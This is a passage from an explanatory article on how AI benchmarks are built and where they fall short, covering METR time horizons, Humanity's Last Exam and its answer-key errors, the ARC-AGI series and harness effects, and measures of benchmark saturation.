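The tasks that would distinguish between the best systems also take the most labour to time. Four people working on a 27-hour task would need 108 hours in total, nearly three working weeks, and some of them might fail. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks in its suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By then, models were reaching the upper end of that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, the guesswork in estimating how long they take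 people, and the fact that the suite was nearly saturated.

Averaging only the successful attempts may also understate how long a task would take a typical engineer, if only the fastest engineers finish it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend without changing its slope. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

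METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Because success on such tasks depends on a judge, the results are harder to put on the same curve as those from tasks with an automatic check. Even on software tasks, performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than an algorithm scoring it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

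Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, horizons that others had estimated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because it uses horizons converted from index scores rather than measured directly. Still, it suggests that two tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty if only one has clear instructions and an automatic check.

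### Rating what an item demands

The time people take on a task is a single number that doesn't explain why the task is hard. The demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues are meant to explain this, and a language model can produce them by reading the item. Of their 18 scales, 11 cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover extraneous demands (volume and how unusual the item is). A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and its rubric describes every level and gives three examples.

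GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their ratings after the discussion.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only items that place no higher demand on any other scale. They fit a curve to the success rate at each level and define the ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. On knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and an average accuracy of 62%. Repeating the level 5 items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding hard items in this way therefore lowers a benchmark's scores without showing anything new about the model.

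The ratings also suggest why an item is hard. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability. For actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each language model's results. The table gives the probability that each statistical model ranked a solved item above a failed one, where 0.5 is chance.

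| Items to predict | Average over 15 models |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

Each predictor covers a single model, so a high score can't merely reflect that strong models succeed more often. It may still partly reflect the predictor's ability to distinguish easy benchmarks from hard ones, which is less useful to someone choosing among items for the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor instead of four seconds on a laptop chip. On unfamiliar tasks, its score fell to 0.79.

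Predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, where scores dropped by 0.05 to 0.11. The best models still solved a good share of the level 5 items, so the battery had too few items hard enough to show where they fail. The scales have no upper limit, but someone has to find or write items for the higher levels.

Ratings by language models may also drift as the models improve. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well models predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. The best, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with the actual levels, where 1 is perfect, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Detailed rubrics probably reduce this problem, because the rater has to judge what an item requires instead of how hard it seems.

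A designer can use the ratings before running any models. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination, which its designers present as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of low demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small subsets of items that are cheaper to run. For tests of generalisation, the most relevant scale is the one for unusual items, but it rests on the rater's guess about what appears in books and on the web and doesn't measure what a particular system has learned.

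### Humanity's Last Exam

Designers can skip these methods and keep only the questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is the best-known benchmark built this way. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds.

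Contributors had to submit original questions with a short, checkable answer that a web search wouldn't turn up. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Selection then worked as follows:

1. Several leading language models attempted the question. It went forward if they all failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing.
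2. Experts with graduate degrees in the field reviewed it one to three times and helped the contributor improve it.
3. Organisers and trained reviewers chose the final questions and kept some of them private, to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the first step. The first scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. The organisers describe the low scores as "partially by design". They say the scores weren't zero because models answer inconsistently, so some questions got through because a model happened to miss them.

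Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the top score had risen to 44.7% by April 2026. Stronger models have come out since then.

Under item response theory, the exam has probably become more informative as it has become easier. If every question had the same discrimination and the same chance of success, each would give 0.07 units of information at o1's first score of 8% and 0.25 at a score of 44.7%. The organisers warned that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

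### What selection by failure selects

A model is also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the filter lets nearly all such questions through. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, it rises to 51%. The result therefore depends more on the reviewers as models improve. Even in the 80% case, reviewers would have to catch four out of five wrong keys to bring the share back to 5%.

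Audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that reviewers missed many wrong answers in its answer key. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson, a synthetic element that has existed only as a few atoms and is probably not a gas. FutureHouse pointed out that reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. The organisers' later review put the share of disputed answers in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. Even 18% is larger than the difference in scores between many pairs of leading models.

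The filter also favours questions that the chosen models are bad at. Suppose two models each solve half of all questions, with unrelated errors. If the designer keeps only the questions that one of them failed, that model scores zero and the other still scores 50%. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that such a test rewards models for being different from the one in the filter rather than for being better. They added that it drops questions that test abilities the task requires but current models already have.

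Defenders of adversarial data collection, in which people write questions to defeat a model, accept part of this. Kiela and colleagues (2021), who presented a platform for it in *Dynabench*, conceded that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. They proposed using several different models in the filter, having other people verify the questions, and repeating the process as models improve. They also recommended testing on the questions from every round and on ordinary test sets, so that abilities the latest round no longer tests still count.

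Some evidence suggests that questions collected this way contain more than the quirks of a single model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds of collection for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. This shows that the examples are useful for training, but not that they are fair for ranking models.

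Humanity's Last Exam followed some of this advice, since it used several models and expert reviewers. The rise to 44.7% shows that much of the exam was solvable, but it doesn't settle the objection about particular weaknesses, because later models probably lack the quirks of earlier ones, which would also raise scores. The filter also doesn't distinguish questions that require new reasoning from those that depend on obscure facts. The organisers allowed questions about trivia and local customs as long as the answer was clear, so some of the difficulty has little to do with generalisation.

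The most direct way to catch wrong answer keys is to have people who haven't seen the answer attempt each question, as the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do. This is easy for a puzzle that an ordinary person can solve in minutes, but if only a few specialists can answer a question, the designer may not find anyone qualified to check it besides the person who wrote it.

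## ARC-AGI: a benchmark series made harder twice

ARC-AGI is a benchmark series that tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. Chollet released the first version in 2019, in the same paper as the formula for generalisation difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and holds yearly competitions. It has redesigned the benchmark twice, first by making the puzzles longer and then by replacing them with games.

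### From short puzzles to longer ones

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every task has its own rule, so a system can't pass by remembering earlier answers.

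People find these tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Computers did much worse for years. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports a score of about 20% for the winner of the first competition, in 2020. That program tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, using networks that kept training during the test. Larger language models improved scores little until developers built models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

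ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks to make sure people could solve every one. A task takes a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

The extra steps still separate weaker models from stronger ones. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, a model called Inkling scores 79.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, scores 98.5% and 95.8%. Ten entries on the page share the same 98.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, so that benchmark no longer ranks the leading models.

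Systems in the yearly competition must run offline, without access to a commercial model. ARC Prize reported that the best of them scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games in March 2026. Designers made each one by hand (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. The player isn't told the rules or how to win.

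A grid puzzle supplies all its evidence at the start, whereas a game requires the player to decide which actions will reveal something useful, guess the goal from the results and plan a way to reach it. The game format addresses Legg and Hutter's criticism that the C-test is static.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial on the basic interaction, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. A player who has learned each mechanic separately still has to work out how they interact, which is a form of compositional generalisation. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played it with a tool for running code, the model first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols.

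The designers reject games that only scale up a single mechanic. But later levels are usually longer as well as more varied, so some of their difficulty may come from length. In the game vc33, for example, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50.

The time people take to finish ARC-AGI-3 games is a poor guide to how hard the games were for models. People who finished a game typically needed 8.1 minutes for all its levels, not much more than the five minutes for one ARC-AGI-2 task. But in July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

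### Which games the designers accepted

The team tested 414 candidate games on people and used three numerical limits to decide which were suitable.

The first limit is that a player who presses keys at random should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. To check this, a program maps the level's states and every action that leads from one to another, then calculates the chance of winning at random, or at least puts bounds on it. If there are five keys and only one sequence of moves wins, a random attempt finds a five-move solution once in 5⁵ = 3,125 tries, which is too often, and a six-move solution once in 15,625. Tutorial levels are exempt. In the first level of the game ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries.

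This rules out winning by blind luck but not by search. The foundation held a preview competition with three hidden games in the summer of 2025. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first. The runner-up scored 6.71% by keeping a map of the states it had visited. The technical report describes both methods as informed search that relied on chance to reach a winning combination.

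Under the second limit, two games are too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If each game needs 400 lines on its own, the games are too alike if a 400-line program solves both. A 500-line program would be too long to meet this threshold, even though it adds only 100 lines to what the first game needs.

The rule is even more lenient if the separate programs are already as short as possible. A program that solves both games also solves the one with the longer program, so it can't be shorter than that program. The pair can then fail only if the two programs are equally long and one of them solves both games. Programs that people write are usually longer than necessary, so a few more pairs may fail in practice. The rule mostly guards against near-copies and doesn't guarantee that each game requires a new idea.

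The third limit is that each game had few human testers, so chance plays a large part. About ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them had to complete every level on their first encounter with it for the game to pass. A game that only one person in ten can solve would still pass about 26% of the time.

People found some of the public games much harder than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for all 25. All ten players of r11l solved it, but only two of the fourteen players of bp35 did. In total, players completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The testers received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and only $5 more for each game they completed, so some may have given up on games they could have solved.

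When a game failed the test, the designers looked for the level where most people stopped and watched recordings of their play. This helped them tell a hard problem from an unclear one. In cd82, for example, two of eleven players never got past the second level, but most of those who did went on to finish the game. ARC Prize concludes that the game is hard at the start rather than throughout.

### The private games

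Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder for both people and AI systems, and many of their mechanics don't appear in the public games. The foundation uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the remaining 55 for the competition.

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, and developers could train on the public ones. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration. The foundation excludes scores on these games from its official leaderboard, and has released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

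### Scoring by number of actions

The score compares how many actions a system and people need to complete each level. If people take *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system gets (*h*/*a*)² for the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

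Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and the fifth for 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people do, and then gets stuck, scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize has revised two of these rules. The human baseline h, originally the second-best player's number of actions, is now the median among the people who completed the level. Under the old rule, one lucky early choice could set a standard that other players couldn't match. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one, though the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

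The technical report's text gives the new maximum as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which would allow 132%.

Official tests also stop a system when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore earns at least (1/5)², or 4%, so the 1% in the example can't occur in an official run.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. The baseline for a level includes only the people who completed it, and only two people completed the last level of bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one.

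### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows no progress by May, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which differ in what they let the model remember. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one adapted to its provider, OpenAI.

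| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

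The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It must be the provider's harness, since the standard score is 81.2%.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 measured something that the earlier grid puzzles had missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%, though different harnesses may account for part of this gap.

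Offline systems improved too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### What the harness gap shows

The standard harness shows a model its past moves and any notes it wrote in its replies. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

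ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with these two features at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

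Reasoning effort has a large effect on scores in the standard harness, probably because thinking more before each move makes up for some of the lost memory. It has almost no effect in the provider's harness. Oddly, in the standard harness, the model scores 18 points higher with reasoning off than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

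In the standard harness, Astra therefore mostly lacked memory, not the ability to work out the games. The model still matters at least as much as the harness, despite the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it was tested on the easier public games. Neither feature contains any advice about ARC-AGI-3. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, but the article and ARC Prize's own page give the same two headline scores.

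The gap doesn't show which harness compares models with people more fairly. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, which is an argument for the provider's harness. But only the provider can see the reasoning its harness preserves. ARC Prize still thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, which treats all companies alike. It now publishes both scores, although the technical report said in April that official scores would not use a harness.

 

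According to The Decoder, when OpenAI published its July result, Chollet welcomed the company's progress on how best to test its models. He saw "a potential parity issue" in providers using different settings, but considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two points in the providers' own harnesses. Anyone who quotes an ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has to name the harness.

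A harness built specifically for these games can contain strategies that the model would otherwise have to find. A team at Duke University built one while looking at a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. It reached 99% in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Since anyone can study the public games, this score doesn't show how well the method would handle unfamiliar ones.

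### Training on similar tasks

The designers believe that leading models had been trained on a large amount of ARC-like data before ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor this code, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

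This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but weak evidence about its score. The public tasks had been online for years, so the code could have entered the training data unintentionally. The designers leave open whether the exposure was deliberate.

They also describe how a developer could exploit the format without seeing any private tasks. A model generates new grid puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers the space of possible puzzles so densely that any private task is close to one the model has trained on. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the secret tasks resemble the public ones, so the designers gave the private games different mechanics.

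A developer could still generate large numbers of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems that haven't been prepared this way, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra reports no sign comparable to the colour code. The rise from 0.43% to 62.7% between May and September could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games or both, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations.

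### How the designers read the results

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. Astra, at maximum effort in the provider's harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary, because a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. For the best models, the squared ratio therefore adds little to a count of completed levels.

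Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. ARC Prize takes this as a sign that the model turns an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules. ARC Prize calls the result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

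The results fit poorly with the technical report's account of what models can do. In April, the report argued that reasoning models succeed where they know enough about a field and can check their answers exactly. The games exclude outside knowledge and give little feedback before a level ends, so by that account they should have stayed hard for longer. The account could still be right if developers trained their models on similar games.

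By December the organisers were comparing the games with research. According to Faisal, they pointed to OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to Levent Alpöge's proof, with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought this work drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration.

### Does the theory shape the items?

Hernández-Orallo objects that ARC-AGI's items don't use the theory behind the benchmark. In the C-test, by contrast, the calculated Kt complexity of a series sets its difficulty level. Chollet's formula can't set difficulty levels this way because nobody can compute it, and ARC-AGI's limits on luck, similarity and human success don't depend on the formula.

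The theory does have some influence on ARC-AGI-3 as a whole. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the scoring rule roughly measures this, using actions as a proxy for experience. The similarity check compares program lengths, as the formula does. But neither assigns a difficulty to a game, so the objection still holds for individual games. Without a measure of difficulty to increase, the designers turned to a new kind of task when models mastered the games.

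The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will require systems to create new ideas rather than apply known ones, and Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Unlike a game, which ends when the player wins, an invention has no fixed end point, so the designers will need another way to decide what counts as success.

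## Why tests of fixed difficulty saturate

All three versions of ARC-AGI were hard at first and later nearly solved, although the tasks in each version hardly changed. Scores on any test of fixed difficulty will approach the maximum if systems keep improving. In item response theory terms, suppose every item has the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. A model whose ability equals that difficulty scores 50%, and a model half a unit better scores 62%. After both gain four units of ability, they score 98.2% and 98.9%. The better model is still half a unit ahead, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 12 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance.

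### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the best models and are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the best models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, for example, improved little for years until developers built reasoning models. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because models can all match people and still differ from one another.

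To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of items, and SE is the standard error, the amount the gap between the two scores would typically vary by chance with a different set of similar items. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and one of 0.9 or more very high.

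In ordinary statistics, α would be 1. They set it to 0.5, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20, and one with 10,000 items as if it had 100. They chose this value because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise almost always look unsaturated.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%. On a 400-item test, SE is √(0.1294/20) = 0.080, so R is 0.50 and the index is 0.78. On a 10,000-item test, SE is 0.036, R is 1.11 and the index is 0.29. The same two scores therefore count as high saturation on the small test and low saturation on the large one. This makes sense, since a four-point gap is less likely to be chance when there are more items. But the result depends just as much on α:

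| Items | Index if α = 0 | Index if α = 0.5 | Index if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.29 | practically 0 |

The gap on the 400-item test is 2.2 ordinary standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for a real difference, yet the index rates the test as highly saturated. The same happens with real benchmarks. The table below lists five of the paper's examples, and its last column converts each gap into ordinary standard errors.

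| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

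Only LiveBench and MATH-500 could no longer separate the best model from the fifth-best when judged by the ordinary standard error. That error may be too small, since it leaves out other sources of noise, such as prompt wording. Even so, the index is better for ranking benchmarks by how closely their top scores cluster than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is still useful.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses another measure, the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period. This measure ignores the number of items, so it would give both tests in the example the same value. Either measure can change when someone adds or removes a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends judging saturation for a dated group of models tested under a stated procedure.

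### Ceilings below 100%

The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation because it uses the highest score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index value of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as probable stagnation.

The true ceiling is often unknown. If 6% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, a flawless test taker scores about 94%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that some tasks also have a ceiling because the question doesn't fully determine the answer. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the question removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely before reading the question and two are equally likely afterwards. The question has removed two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the reliability ceiling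 is 2/3. No model can be right more than half the time on average, because it still has to guess between two answers. The designer can add missing facts to the question, but rewording it won't help when the answer depends on taste.

Majumdar applied the saturation index to different types of task. Top scores were near 100% on the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, but bunched well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This would be expected if writing tasks have a lower ceiling, but scores also bunched below the maximum on LiveBench, whose questions have objective answers. Bunching alone therefore can't show that models have reached a permanent limit.

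### What predicted saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of which had appeared in developers' reports. They rated 29 as highly saturated, and 14 of those as very highly saturated. A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They found no clear benefit from keeping the test private, asking for open-ended answers or writing varied questions instead of filling in templates.

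The finding about the number of items follows partly from how the index is calculated. As the 95% and 91% example shows, a larger test gets a lower index even when the scores are identical. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the study can't show how much they delay saturation beyond the effect of the formula itself.

The evidence on age is mixed. Highly saturated benchmarks made up 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age had a clearer effect in a regression that included all the properties together. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a familiar test. A simpler explanation is that designers built older benchmarks to challenge weaker models, so those benchmarks are easier for current ones. The regression did not include benchmark difficulty,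 so it can't separate these explanations. The 42.9% figure may be more useful to designers, because it means that a benchmark can, within two years, lose much of its power to separate the best models.

Only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy helps. If keeping a test private halved the share of highly saturated benchmarks, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that privacy isn't enough, since models reached nearly perfect scores on private games within eight months. Models can still get better at a task when private items stop them from memorising the answers.

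The findings on question format are also uncertain. Templated and other benchmarks did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), but with only 14 templated benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The comparison of 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks is somewhat stronger, because the groups are larger and similar in age.

The count of 29 depends on α. When α was changed from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. When it was changed to 0, 23.3% did. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks was much more stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The claim that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore safer than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

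Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. They gave ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, as examples that had stayed relatively unsaturated despite long exposure. The leading models have since tied on ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of exactly 1, so expert design may have delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

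### When saturation is a success

If a test measures the intended ability and has a sound answer key, scores near the ceiling mean that models have learned the task. Akhtar and colleagues consider this a sign of progress. A test of ten-digit addition, for example, has served its purpose once every model passes it.

Saturation is a problem when models get the same score but still differ in the ability a test measures. A harder test of that ability can reveal the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, for example, tied on ARC-AGI-1 but were far apart on ARC-AGI-3. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved as many as 59 places when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, switched its leaderboard of open models to harder tests. Neither case proves that the added difficulty alone separated the models, because the new tests may also require abilities that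 the old ones didn't cover.

Flawed items can also make scores level off before models have mastered the task. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had checks that rejected correct solutions.

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still separate weaker ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Indian models get their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, benchmarks with no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It also warns that developers may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or to make their models look better, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

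### More items or harder items

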